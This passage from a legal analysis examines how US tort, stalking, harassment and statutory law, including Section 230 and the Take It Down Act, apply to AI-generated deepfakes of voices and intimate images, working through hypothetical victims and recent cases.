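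The bus driver has a slightly stronger case. The man who faked the picture of her at the rally did so to make his candidate look popular, which is a benefit even though nobody paid him. Minnesota's highest court recognised appropriation in the same case in which it rejected false light, so she could bring an appropriation claim there. He would argue that his picture is political speech, and she would answer that there was no news event for him to report.

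Rothman would point to the other torts on her list, such as defamation, false light and emotional distress. These are usually enough when a convincing fake damages someone's reputation, but they are mostly inadequate for a sexual image labelled as fake. Angwin's general worry is justified in that case, although her own lawsuit is not evidence for it.

The liability of a company that sells a cloning tool depends largely on who supplied the voice. Lovo offered Kyle Snow, its clone of Lehrman's voice, in its catalogue and used the clone in its tutorials, so it plainly used Lehrman's voice in trade. The maker of the face-swapping app Reface was in a similar position. Kyland Young, a former reality-television contestant, sued it for using his image to promote the app. Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext* records that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2023.

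The colleague who faked the principal's recording, by contrast, supplied the sample of her voice himself. The cloning company did not choose her and may not have known she existed. It earned a subscription fee, but it is a stretch to say that it "used" her likeness, and the older cases on advertising agencies are little help. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 applies directly to some toolmakers. Elsewhere, a victim would have to persuade a judge to extend the tort and might also have to overcome Section 230, whose exception for intellectual property may or may not include publicity claims.

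Suno, which generates songs, falls between these positions. Musicians including Jason Isbell allege that users can type in an artist's name and get music that evokes the artist. Suno replies that a prompt is the user's act and that its system replaces names with genre descriptions. On 25 November 2026 the judge denied Suno's request to dismiss the case, but only because the musicians had just filed a new complaint, according to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026). A decision on the merits, if there is one, should show how far a company is liable for likenesses that its customers request.

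### The older law is vague too

The limits of the right of publicity are unclear, although critics of deepfake statutes sometimes write as if the common law had clear ones. Courts have to reconcile the right with the First Amendment. California uses the transformative-use test, which its highest court adopted in 2001 in a case about T-shirts with charcoal drawings of the Three Stooges. The court asked whether the likeness was one of the raw materials of an original work or the "very sum and substance" of the work. The artist lost because his drawings were skilful but literal. The court thought that Andy Warhol's portraits of celebrities might pass, and conceded that the distinction would sometimes be subtle.

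The transformative-use test has been hard to apply ever since. Two musicians lost to a comic-book publisher that had drawn them as half-human worms, but in 2013 two federal appeals courts ruled for college football players whose height, build and shirt numbers had been reproduced in a video game. Both courts split two to one, and one of them overturned a trial judge who had found the same game transformative. The judges agreed on the facts but disagreed on the answer, so a game designer could hardly have predicted it.

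The test is especially awkward for deepfakes because it tends to reward distortion. Olivia de Havilland sued over a television drama about Hollywood feuds in which an actress played her. The trial judge let the case go ahead partly because the producers had tried to make the portrayal realistic. An appeals court reversed in 2018 and held that the series was protected whether or not its makers had paid her. A satirist who makes a lifelike video of a candidate changes the candidate's words but not his face, so on a crude reading of the test, a closer likeness would weaken the satirist's defence.

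New York relies on exceptions instead. Oetken noted that its statute does not reach newsworthy uses or matters of public interest, and most states protect news, satire and biography in some form. The limits of these exceptions are also unclear. In the 1960s the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn won damages from the publisher of a children's biography that invented dialogue and scenes, although the book flattered him. In 2000 New York's highest court ruled against a teenage model whose photographs a magazine had used to illustrate a letter about a drunken sexual encounter that had nothing to do with her, because the article dealt with a newsworthy subject. Spahn's case suggests that a film-maker who clones a living politician's voice for an imagined conversation could be liable, while the model's case suggests that the newsworthiness exception might protect the film.

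The commercial-use requirement spares ordinary speakers most of this uncertainty. A company that clones an actor to sell insurance cannot seriously argue that its ad is satire or biography. The difficult cases arise in entertainment, where defendants usually have lawyers, though even a studio may cut a scene to avoid the cost of two years of litigation. If a legislature keeps the same exceptions but drops the commercial requirement, a teenager who makes a joke video about his headmaster will have to work out whether the video is transformative.

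## Harassment, stalking and intentional infliction of emotional distress

The "AI" label and the lack of commercial use have so far weakened the claims of the student in case C. Harassment laws require neither a falsehood nor a commercial use, because liability depends on what someone did to another person and how it affected her.

People use "harassment law" for a tort, a type of court order, a crime, and a duty on schools and employers. The table gives the usual elements of each. The federal stalking offence is 18 U.S.C. § 2261A, while the rules on protective orders vary by state.

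| Law | Who acts against whom | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | The victim sues the wrongdoer for money | Extreme and outrageous conduct, intent or recklessness, and severe emotional distress as a result |
| Civil protective order | The victim asks a judge to restrain the harasser | Usually violence, a threat of violence, or a course of conduct that would seriously distress a reasonable person |
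| Federal cyberstalking | Prosecutors charge the harasser, who usually faces up to five years in prison | Intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate (or to watch someone for those ends), a course of conduct by mail, internet or similar means, and either reasonable fear of death or serious injury or substantial emotional distress |
| Title IX | A student sues a school that takes federal money | Sexual harassment so severe, pervasive and objectively offensive that it denies her equal access to education, which the school knew about and met with deliberate indifference |
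| Title VII | An employee sues an employer with 15 or more staff | Unwelcome harassment because of sex or another protected trait, severe or pervasive enough to make the workplace abusive, for which the employer is responsible |

### How outrageous is outrageous?

Despite its name, intentional infliction of emotional distress requires only recklessness. A person who says he was only joking can still be liable if he knew the joke would very probably devastate its target. Plaintiffs face a greater obstacle in proving that the conduct was extreme. The Restatement's commentary describes behavior "beyond all possible bounds of decency", and judges dismiss many claims over conduct that was merely cruel. In May 2026 an Illinois appeals court held that posting a video of a ten-year-old hockey player's "tantrum" did not qualify (Volokh 2026, *Posting Video of 10-Year-Old Hockey Player's "Tantrum"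 Isn't Intentional Infliction*).

Claims over fake nudes should fare better than that. One court awarded $425,000 to a woman whose former boyfriend had posted real nude pictures of her on 23 websites, and a jury could easily find a realistic fake about as cruel. But the best-known recent deepfake case, *Pete v. Cooper*, involved much more than the fake.

Megan Pete, the rapper Megan Thee Stallion, testified at the trial that led to the musician Tory Lanez's 2022 conviction for shooting at her. She later sued Milagro Cooper, an online commentator, for a campaign that included accusing her of perjury, calling her a drunk and directing followers to a deepfake pornographic video of her. In February 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Cecilia Altonaga, refused to dismiss the emotional distress claim. She wrote that the allegations sufficed together, though any one might not alone, according to The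 Volokh Conspiracy's *Megan Thee Stallion's Defamation Lawsuit Against "Online Personality"* (2025). Her reasons included the allegation that Cooper knew the shooting had left Pete traumatized.

In December 2025 the jury awarded Pete $8,000 for emotional distress, plus $1,000 in punitive damages, and $50,000 for the video under a Florida statute on altered sexual images (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Megan Thee Stallion Wins $75K*, 2025). Jurors may have been trying not to pay her twice for the same distress, so the amounts do not show the relative worth of the two claims. The claims differed more clearly in what Pete had to prove. The statute required one video and Cooper's willful and malicious promotion of it, while the tort required outrageous conduct and severe distress.

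Altonaga threw out the defamation part of the verdict but restored it in May 2026, bringing the total back to $75,000, according to AllHipHop's *Federal Judge Reinstates Megan Thee Stallion's Defamation Claim* (2026). In June she refused to let Cooper delay payment during the appeal, as Seldon (2026) reports in *Milagro Gramz's Request To Delay Paying $75K Judgment To Megan Thee Stallion*.

### *Falwell* and *Snyder*

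Volokh criticized Altonaga's reasoning because it could apply to opinions and true statements about a public figure as easily as to lies. He wanted her to tell jurors that they could not find for Pete on emotional distress unless the speech was false and defamatory. The question on the verdict form (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) mentions only "extreme and outrageous conduct", although the judge's instructions may have included that requirement.

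His objection rests on *Hustler Magazine Inc v Falwell* (1988). Hustler printed a mock liquor advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably take the parody as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. An appeals court upheld the award, holding that the only issue was whether the publication was outrageous enough.

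The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that public figures and public officials cannot recover for emotional distress over a publication like Hustler's unless it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The Court found "outrageousness" too subjective a standard because it would let jurors punish a speaker for views they disliked.

*Falwell* requires famous plaintiffs to prove falsity, which the tort itself does not. Hustler had told readers in a small notice not to take the advertisement seriously. The candidate in case D cannot avoid the weakness in his defamation claim by suing for distress instead. A celebrity depicted in a labeled sexual fake has a similar problem, though she could argue that *Falwell* was about satire and that pornography made with her face is not a comment on anything she has done.

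The First Amendment can also defeat emotional distress claims by private people. In 2006 members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed near the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a Marine killed in Iraq, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". His father, who was not a public figure, won a verdict of millions of dollars on emotional distress and related claims. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) the Supreme Court set the verdict aside by eight votes to one. It held that the First Amendment protected the picketers from tort liability because they spoke on public land about matters of public concern, such as the country's moral conduct.

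The justices described their holding in *Snyder* as narrow, and their account of "public concern" helps victims of sexual fakes. Their example of speech that failed the test came from an earlier case about videos a police officer had made of himself in sexual acts. A fake nude of an unknown student is of even less public concern. Speech on private matters still has some constitutional protection, but *Snyder* would not stop the student from suing.

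### Protective orders and stalking prosecutions

A protective order is the quickest of these remedies. Some states offer one only against relatives and partners, while others let anyone apply. In California, a judge normally decides on a temporary order by the next business day and holds a full hearing about three weeks later. The final order can last up to five years. The applicant must show by clear and convincing evidence that the respondent used or threatened violence, or engaged in a course of conduct that served no legitimate purpose and caused her substantial distress. Disobeying the order is a crime.

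A protective order binds only the person it names, so it is little use against an anonymous account. The judge also has to word it carefully. An order not to contact a woman or post sexual images of her restricts very little speech worth protecting, but an order not to post anything about her would also stop a man from denying her accusations, and a higher court might well strike it down.

"Course of conduct" is also the main limit on the federal crime. A neighboring section of the U.S. Code defines it as two or more acts that show a continuity of purpose. But the crime is broader than the tort in one respect, because it covers conduct that "would be reasonably expected to cause" substantial emotional distress. Prosecutors can therefore charge a man whose victim has not yet found the pictures. A tort plaintiff must have suffered distress, which cannot happen until she knows about the pictures.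 California's highest court has also required that the conduct be directed at the plaintiff or take place in her presence, and a defendant who shared a picture behind her back will argue that he never meant her to see it.

Federal prosecutors have used the stalking statute against AI fakes several times:

- **James Florence, Massachusetts.** Over 16 years he harassed women he knew, posting AI-generated or photoshopped sexual images with their names and home addresses. He also programmed at least three chatbots to pose as one victim, hold sexual conversations with strangers and tell them how to find her. He pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced him to nine years, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine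 Years* (2025).
- **James Strahler, Ohio.** He sent harassing messages to at least six women, threatened rape, and sent one victim's co-workers an AI-made video of her having sex with her father. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes*, reports his plea of April 2026 to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of children and publishing "digital forgeries" under the Take It Down Act. He received 15 years, as 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports.
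- **Anthony Belford, New York.** A grand jury indicted him in June 2026 on one count of cyberstalking a college student in Georgia. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia, in *New York Man Faces Federal Cyberstalking Charge* (2026), alleges that he posted AI-generated nudes of her from accounts that appeared to be hers, and sent racist messages to student groups in her name. These are allegations, and he is presumed innocent.

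Prosecutors charged Florence in September 2024, eight months before the Take It Down Act became law, so they did not need a deepfake statute to send him to prison. But all three cases involve months or years of repeated acts, and each includes something besides the images, such as threats or impersonation. Joshua Stilman's campaign was shorter. In early 2025 he made AI nudes of a social media influencer and threatened to send them to her nearly 100,000 followers unless she kept answering his messages. He pleaded guilty in January 2026 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan, *Commerce Township man pleads guilty to using AI-generated pornography*, 2026). None of these convictions shows that the statute covers someone who sends one picture once and threatens nobody.

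### Threats, jokes and bad motives

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court considered whether a person can be convicted for threatening messages without understanding that they are threatening. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts when she blocked him. Some suggested that he was watching her or wished her dead. Colorado convicted him of stalking, and prosecutors had to show only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

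The justices vacated the conviction. They held that to punish someone for threats of violence, the state must prove he had some awareness of how threatening his words were. Recklessness is enough, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see his messages as threats of violence. A man who sends a woman a fake video of her murder can no longer be convicted of threatening her merely because a reasonable person would have been afraid, but calling it a joke will not help him much if he saw the risk and ignored it.

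*Counterman* sets the mental state for threats of violence, though it is often miscited as a general rule for online abuse. A fake nude sent without any threat falls outside the exception for threats, so a prosecutor needs some other reason why the First Amendment permits the charge.

The federal statute already requires more than recklessness, since the defendant must intend to harass or intimidate, and one appeals court has narrowed it further. After Georgetown's law school rejected Ho Ka Terence Yung, he took revenge on the alumnus who had interviewed him by publishing fake obituaries of the man's wife and son and fake sex advertisements that brought strangers to the family's home. In 2022 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighboring states, upheld his conviction but read "harass" to mean distressing someone by threats, intimidation or similar means. Under that reading,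 a classmate who meant only to amuse his friends has committed no federal crime, and even one who meant to humiliate the victim has a decent defense.

Some courts hold that a wish to annoy or distress can turn otherwise protected speech into criminal harassment. Volokh (2019), in *The Freedom of Speech and Bad Purposes*, considers such purpose tests unsound on balance. His worry is realistic for political speech. A comedian who posts a new fake of the same candidate every week, hoping to distress him, has a hostile purpose and a course of conduct, and Section 2261A contains no exception for satire, though the Third Circuit's reading would probably protect her. Volokh's argument is weaker for sexual fakes of private people, because a purpose test would usually endanger little valuable speech there.

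### Schools and employers

Title VII, part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Title IX, a 1972 law on sex discrimination in education, work differently because the defendant is an institution. "The employer doesn't need to have created the deep fake," the lawyer Schwanda Rountree says in Bloomberg Government's *AI Deepfakes Spawn New Breed of Workplace Harassment Lawsuits* (2026). When a co-worker made it, the employer is usually liable if it knew or should have known about the harassment and failed to take reasonable steps. Employers are more easily held liable for harassment by supervisors.

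Two suits filed in December 2025 involve AI fakes. Collin Pearson, a Washington state trooper, alleges that colleagues made and circulated an AI video of him kissing another uniformed officer, to mock his sexual orientation. Bree Smith Friedrichs, a former television meteorologist in Nashville, alleges that her station failed to deal with anonymous sexual deepfakes of her. The station, NewsChannel 5, says it will defend itself aggressively. Pearson's allegations fit the law better, because his own colleagues allegedly made the video. Friedrichs will have to show what her station could have done about strangers on the internet, and she may do better with her other complaints of sexism and retaliation.

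Title IX is harder to use. In *Davis v. Monroe County Board of Education* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a school is liable for damages for harassment by a student only if it had substantial control over both the harasser and the setting, actually knew about the harassment, and was deliberately indifferent to it. The harassment must be severe *and* pervasive, while under Title VII either is enough, and the Court thought a single incident between students was unlikely to qualify. A school also may not have substantial control over a group chat on private phones. But in 2018 an appeals court let students sue the University of Mary Washington over abuse on the anonymous app Yik Yak, partly because some of it was sent over the university's wireless network.

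### The student's case

Intentional infliction of emotional distress is the student's best claim. She is a private person, the picture concerns nothing public, and the "AI" label is no defense, because the classmate wronged her by sexualizing her in front of people she knows. The label may even hurt him by showing that he knew what he was sending. He will say it was a joke that she was never supposed to see, but with twelve classmates in the chat, a jury could find that he ignored an obvious risk that one of them would tell her. She will have more trouble persuading a judge that sending one picture was extreme enough, and proving severe distress with evidence such as a therapist's records or a term of missed classes.

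She would probably not get a protective order in a state like California, because a single message to a group chat is hard to call a course of conduct and he has not threatened her. The federal stalking charge fails for the same reason, and probably also because he did not intend to harass her. A charge under a law written for intimate images would not have these problems. A state stalking law might be easier to satisfy, but a local prosecutor would have to be willing to bring the case.

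Title VII is irrelevant unless she and the classmate also work together. She should report the picture in writing to the university's Title IX coordinator, because under Title IX the university is liable only for harassment it knows about. A sensible university would discipline the classmate within weeks, which may be all she wants. If it did nothing, she could sue, but one picture might not count as pervasive harassment. Most of her harm is emotional distress, and many lower courts refuse damages for that in Title IX cases, following a 2022 Supreme Court ruling about other federal funding laws.

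Her legal position is much stronger if the classmate does it again. Suppose that a week later he sends a second picture to her sports team, with her room number and an invitation to visit. She can now show a course of conduct and has good evidence that he means to frighten her, so a judge could restrain him and a prosecutor could charge him. The university would have a known and continuing problem to deal with, and it would be easy to persuade a jury that his conduct was outrageous.

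## Why a valid tort claim may still bring no remedy

The student in case C knows which classmate sent the picture, and the principal knows which colleague made the recording. Suppose instead that an unknown person had posted the recording on a local forum as "TownWatcher". The principal's defamation claim would be just as strong, but she would have no identified defendant to serve.

### Finding the maker

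A plaintiff may sue an unknown person as "John Doe" and then use subpoenas, legally binding demands for information, to learn his name. The principal would first subpoena the forum for the poster's IP address, the number that identified his internet connection when he posted, and then subpoena the internet provider to learn which customer was using that number.

The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so a judge should not order disclosure of a poster's name merely because someone has sued. The New Jersey Appellate Division set out an influential test in *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001) and quoted it in full in *Immunomedics, Inc. v. Jean Doe*, decided the same day. The plaintiff must try to notify the poster, including on the message board he used, and give him time to object. She must identify the exact statements and produce evidence for each element of her claim. The judge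 then weighs the poster's right to anonymity against the strength of her case and her need for his name.

Dendrite failed because it could not show that the messages had harmed it. Immunomedics, a drug company, succeeded against a self-described "worried employee" who had posted that it was out of stock in Europe. The company admitted that her messages were true, but its evidence that employees were bound by a confidentiality agreement was enough for a contract claim.

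The Delaware Supreme Court's *John Doe No. 1 v. Cahill* (2005) simplified the test. Someone calling himself "Proud Citizen" had written on a local newspaper's blog that a town councilman, Patrick Cahill, showed "obvious mental deterioration" and was paranoid. The trial judge ordered Comcast to name the poster because Cahill had sued in good faith. The justices reversed and kept only two of the *Dendrite* requirements, notice to the poster and enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment. They worried that some plaintiffs sue only to learn a critic's name and then take revenge outside court. In a New York appeal, a law clinic argued similarly that unmasking a speaker causes harm even if the plaintiff later loses, according to Stanford Law School's *NY Appellate Court Protects Anonymous Speech Following Juelsgaard Clinic Brief* (2024).

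The principal should pass either test. She can supply the recording, a sworn statement that she never spoke the words, and a statement from a teacher who heard it and believed it. She does not have to show what TownWatcher was thinking, because the Delaware justices accepted that even a public figure cannot prove actual malice against someone she has not identified. The candidate in case D would probably fail if he tried to unmask an anonymous comedian, since he would have no evidence that reasonable viewers took the parody as fact. These tests mostly stop weak claims, and a looser rule would also help officials unmask their critics. The Media Law Resource Center's *Digital Review Dec 2025 Jan 2026* (2026) records that the Department of Homeland Security used summonses to try to identify people who had posted videos of immigration agents, and withdrew the summonses after those people objected.

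Copyright law lets a court clerk issue a subpoena to identify an anonymous poster before any judge has looked at the claim. A victim could try this if the fake was made from a selfie she took, because she owns the copyright in the selfie. According to the Media Law Resource Center, a federal court in Maryland refused to quash such a subpoena to the domain registrar GoDaddy. But Internet Cases' *Court will not allow TikTok creator to identify anonymous Redditor* describes a judge who quashed one that a TikTok performer had sought to identify a critic who had posted 27 seconds of his livestream.

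Even a victim with a valid claim may be unable to identify the maker. The IP address may lead to a public library, a shared house, or a privacy service that keeps no records, and the forum may have deleted its logs before she hired a lawyer. Peng and Lee write that perpetrators are "often untraceable", which is plausible but is not a rate. Court records are a poor source for one because victims who cannot identify the maker may never sue, and the prosecutions for AI-assisted stalking all had a named defendant.

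### Borders, time and money

If TownWatcher lives abroad, the principal needs a court with power over him. He must have directed some activity at her state, and her claim must arise from or relate to that activity. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court let a California actress sue two Florida journalists in California because their story was about her life there and harmed her there. A fake recording aimed at one town's school could meet the same standard. But even if she wins, she can collect only where he has assets, and a foreign court may not enforce the judgment.

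Companies can also escape a claim because the court lacks jurisdiction over them. In 2018, Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television presenter, learned that a photograph of her in a convenience store, taken without her knowledge, was circulating online. A dating app had used it in a Facebook advertisement, and a Reddit thread linked to a copy on the image site Imgur. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), the Third Circuit dismissed Reddit and Imgur from the case because their business in Pennsylvania was unrelated to the photograph.

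Hepp sued in 2019, won her appeal in September 2021, and settled with Facebook's owner by May 2023, according to the law professor Michael Goodyear's *Dignity and Deepfakes*. In nearly four years of litigation, no court ruled on whether the advertisement violated her rights. In *Cahill*, the dispute over the poster's identity alone took eleven months, and the councilman lost. Walters's suit against OpenAI lasted almost two years before the judge granted the company summary judgment. These cases were contested and raised difficult legal questions, so they probably took longer than most. They show little about cost, because judges rarely record what each side spent.

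Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings look for a defendant who can pay, and the student's classmate may own very little. A debt for deliberate injury usually survives bankruptcy, so he might pay her slowly out of his wages for years, but that gives a lawyer little reason to take the case.

Suing can also expose a victim to more abuse. Women who sued xAI over sexual deepfakes generated by its chatbot, Grok, asked to use pseudonyms. xAI opposed the request and tried to compel disclosure of one woman's identity. Internet Cases reports that the judge sided with the women, partly because critics of Grok's deepfakes had often faced harassment campaigns, and partly because the same software could make more fakes of anyone whose name became public.

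### Early dismissal and orders to stop

Most states, including California, have anti-SLAPP laws, named after "strategic lawsuits against public participation", which are lawsuits meant to silence critics. A defendant who shows that the claim arises from speech on a public issue can require the plaintiff to prove with evidence that she will probably win. Discovery (the compulsory exchange of evidence) normally stops in the meantime. A plaintiff who fails loses the case and pays the defendant's legal fees.

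A public-school principal's remarks about race are clearly a public issue, so even a forger might get past the first step. The principal can easily prove that the recording is false, but the evidence tying TownWatcher to it is on his computer, and she cannot demand it while discovery is frozen. A judge may allow limited discovery for good cause, but a careful lawyer would gather what she can before naming anyone. The student's classmate should lose such a motion, because a fake nude in a group chat does not contribute to a public debate. A candidate who sues a comedian over an obvious parody may end up paying for the comedian's defense, as the law intends.

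The principal most wants the recording taken down this week, but an American judge will usually refuse to order it. A court order that forbids speech before anyone has proved it unlawful is a prior restraint, which the First Amendment almost always rules out. Courts have traditionally treated money as the remedy for libel, though they are more willing to restrict speech after judgment. In 2007 California's highest court allowed an order against repeating statements that a judge had already found defamatory. In 2014 the Texas Supreme Court went less far, allowing an order to delete such statements but not one against making similar statements in the future.

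This delay is hard on the principal, but it is justified because a judge in the first week cannot be sure that the recording is fake. In Eric Eiswert's case, his union's experts needed 48 hours, and the police took more than three months. A principal who really had made racist remarks would ask for the same order, and parents would be entitled to hear that recording. The argument for delay is much weaker for the student's picture, which nobody needs to see whether or not it is genuine. It is also weaker for the actor's commercial, because publicity statutes such as New York's and Pennsylvania's expressly provide for injunctions.

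### Hosts that know and do nothing

The forum is easy to find and can delete the recording in seconds, but Section 230 generally protects it even after the principal has reported that the recording is fake. The leading case is *Zeran v. America Online*, decided by a federal appeals court in Virginia in 1997. Shortly after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts joking about the dead and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who knew nothing about it, received many abusive calls and death threats. He complained to AOL, but new advertisements kept appearing. The judges held that making AOL liable after notice would treat it as a publisher, which the statute forbids. They also thought that a service facing such liability would delete whatever anyone complained about.

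Courts still follow this reasoning. *Section 230 Ends Lawsuit by Twitter Premium Subscriber* (Goldman) describes a 2026 Texas case in which a federal judge held that X's refusal to remove an anonymous user's post was a publisher's decision and therefore immune. In May 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that protected X from most claims that it had left child pornography on its site, according to Mealey's *High Court Won’t Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (2026). Declining review does not mean that the justices approve of the ruling, but it leaves those claims barred.

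Winning against the maker may not help either. Dawn Hassell, a California lawyer, won a judgment against a former client over reviews on Yelp, and the trial judge ordered Yelp to delete them. The California Supreme Court struck out that part of the order in 2018 by four votes to three, and the lead opinion relied on Section 230.

Hosts lose this protection when they help to create the material. The law firm Finnegan describes two California cases over scam advertisements in which judges refused to dismiss claims against Meta. The central question in one is whether Meta knew how scammers were using its own advertisement-generating tool. Meta won another case because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough. The actor might use this argument if the advertiser had cloned her voice with the host's software, but it would not help the principal, because the forum only stored a file.

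A recent procedural ruling gives plaintiffs slightly more leverage. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argues that hosts will now face longer and more expensive lawsuits. Some will settle sooner or delete more user content as a result.

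### The intellectual property exception

Section 230 does not "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property", and appeals courts disagree about whether this exception covers the right of publicity. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill*, the Ninth Circuit (2007) read the phrase to mean federal intellectual property only. It reasoned that state laws vary widely and that a website is visible in every state. If each state could define intellectual property, a host would not know whether it was immune until a court ruled.

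In Hepp's case, two of three judges on the Third Circuit disagreed. They pointed out that Congress had specified state or federal law elsewhere in the same subsection, so "any law" should include both. They also cited dictionaries. *Black's Law Dictionary* lists publicity rights as intellectual property, and others list trademarks, which the judges considered a close analogy. Judge Cowen dissented, objecting that his colleagues had created the first real split between appeals courts on the question. The majority's reading fits the words better, though Cowen may well be right about the practical consequences.

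The majority also limited its ruling to a commercial advertisement and a Pennsylvania statute that protects only people who have invested time, effort and money in the value of their likeness. It expressed no opinion on other states' laws.

Those laws may not fare as well. *A Right of Publicity for the Digital Commercial Landscape* (Wilson, 2025) contrasts Hepp with Ratermann, a New York plaintiff who sued several online retailers under that state's likeness statute. The judge dismissed her claims against the retailers because the statute was not an intellectual property law (Finnegan, 2023). That ruling makes New York, the best state for suing an advertiser, a poor one for suing a host. According to Facebook, Arkansas's publicity statute expressly provides that it is not an intellectual property law for this purpose. *Rounding Up Three Recent Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman) describes a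 court that gave this provision no weight because a state cannot decide what a federal law means.

Jurisdiction rules make the split worse for victims. The court dismissed Reddit and Imgur from Hepp's case because they had no relevant connection to Pennsylvania. If she had then sued them in federal court in California, where both are based, the judge would have had to apply the Ninth Circuit's rule.

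Goodyear wants to use the exception to reach platforms generally, without new legislation from Congress. Courts would accept that publicity rights are intellectual property and hold platforms liable for users' fakes on the model of *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010). In that case, a federal appeals court held that a marketplace is liable for counterfeits only if it knows of particular listings and fails to remove them. A platform that received a valid complaint would have to remove the fake, and perhaps block identical copies, unless the First Amendment protected the fake. Courts would also have to stop requiring a commercial use, or the rule would help the actor but not the student.

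That last step is the weak point. Judges have called publicity rights intellectual property largely because they protect the commercial value of a person's identity. Ratermann lost because her judge read the New York statute as redressing an injury to the person. The more a court reshapes the right to cover the student's humiliation, the easier it is for a platform to argue that the claim is really about privacy and that Section 230 bars it. Goodyear replies that intellectual property law can protect dignity as well as money. That may be true, but the Third Circuit relied on the commercial value of identity.

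He also concedes a strong possibility that people will send false notices, and suggests that platforms could ban the senders or publish their names. Removing only exact copies of a reported fake would limit the damage, but someone would still have to judge the first complaint. Under his rule, a moderator would have to apply free-speech exceptions that split appeals judges two to one in the video-game cases.

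### What a new liability rule could change

| Obstacle | Would a new right to sue remove it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody can identify the maker | No |
| The maker lives abroad or has no money | No |
| Unmasking tests | No, because they rest on the First Amendment |
| Ban on orders before judgment | Mostly no, for the same reason |
| Cost of suing | Partly, if the statute awards legal fees or fixed damages and the defendant can pay |
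| Anti-SLAPP laws | Yes, if the state exempts the claim |
| Section 230 | Yes, if Congress changes it or the claim fits an exception |

Legislatures can ease the first two obstacles by means other than liability. Besides creating criminal offenses, they could spare victims the expense of suing by letting state officials bring civil cases, as Kadri and West suggest. A rule requiring hosts to preserve logs once they receive a complaint might help the principal more than a new right to sue.

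Anonymity and Section 230 can also obstruct claims that don't involve AI. Zeran's harasser typed the advertisements, Proud Citizen typed his insults, and the photograph of Hepp was genuine. If either obstacle justifies a new claim, that claim should cover these cases too. A statute limited to AI would give the principal a better remedy against a colleague who cloned her voice than against one who imitated it well.

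The best argument for treating AI fakes separately is that their makers are harder to identify. When a genuine intimate photograph leaks, the victim can often name the few people who had it, but anyone with her graduation picture can make a fake, including strangers in other countries. This difference is real, but it supports remedies that don't require identifying the maker, such as removing the image. A legislature may also reasonably start with one kind of abuse and deal with the rest later.

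But if a removal duty covered only AI images, the host would have to decide whether a picture was AI-made before knowing whether the law applied, even though the woman in it wants it removed either way. The federal 48-hour removal rule avoids that question by covering genuine intimate images as well as fakes.

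## Statutes on sexual deepfakes and on the tools that make them

The student in case C cannot easily show a falsehood, a commercial use or a second incident, so the older claims leave her with little more than an emotional distress suit that a judge might dismiss. Legislators have based sexual deepfake laws on lack of consent, which she can easily prove.

### The federal crime

The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish a "digital forgery", meaning a fake intimate image of an identifiable person. If that person is an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

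- the defendant knowingly published the forgery through an online service
- the person depicted did not consent
- she had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting
- what the image depicts is not a matter of public concern
- the defendant meant to harm her, or the publication did harm her, whether psychologically, financially or in reputation.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison for a fake of an adult and three for a fake of a child. If the fake is of a child, prosecutors must prove a purpose such as humiliating the child or arousing someone. The Act also punishes threats to publish and requires platforms to remove intimate images on request.

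A matching offense for genuine images requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person depicted could expect privacy when the image was made or obtained. That element does not fit a fake, because nobody undressed in front of a camera, so Congress required lack of consent instead.

The student's classmate could be guilty after sending a single picture, even without a threat or any wish to hurt her, if the picture did hurt her. But the "AI" label again complicates the case, because a digital forgery must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable person who views it as a whole. The classmate's lawyer will argue that nobody confuses a picture marked "AI" with a photograph. The prosecutor will argue that the test concerns how the body looks, which a caption doesn't change. The prosecutor's reading better suits the law's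 purpose, but courts read criminal statutes narrowly when the wording is doubtful. Florida's legislature avoided the problem by providing that a disclaimer is no defense.

James Strahler of Ohio, who harassed at least six women, was the first person sentenced under the Act. According to 404 Media, his crimes involved both real and AI-generated images. He pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide what "indistinguishable" means. Given the two- and three-year maximums, most of his 15-year sentence probably came from the other charges. In June 2026 the Justice Department also seized websites that published forged nudes (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). Both cases leave open whether a federal prosecutor would bring charges over one picture in a chat of twelve people.

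### A right to sue

The Take It Down Act gives victims no right to sue the person who published the fake. Since 2022 a separate federal law has let people sue over the disclosure of genuine intimate images, and a bill called the DEFIANCE Act would extend that law to fakes. The Senate passed the bill in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The Senate passed it again, without objection, on 13 January 2026 and sent it to the House.

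Many states already offer something similar. Minnesota, for example, has let victims sue over sexual deepfakes since 2023.

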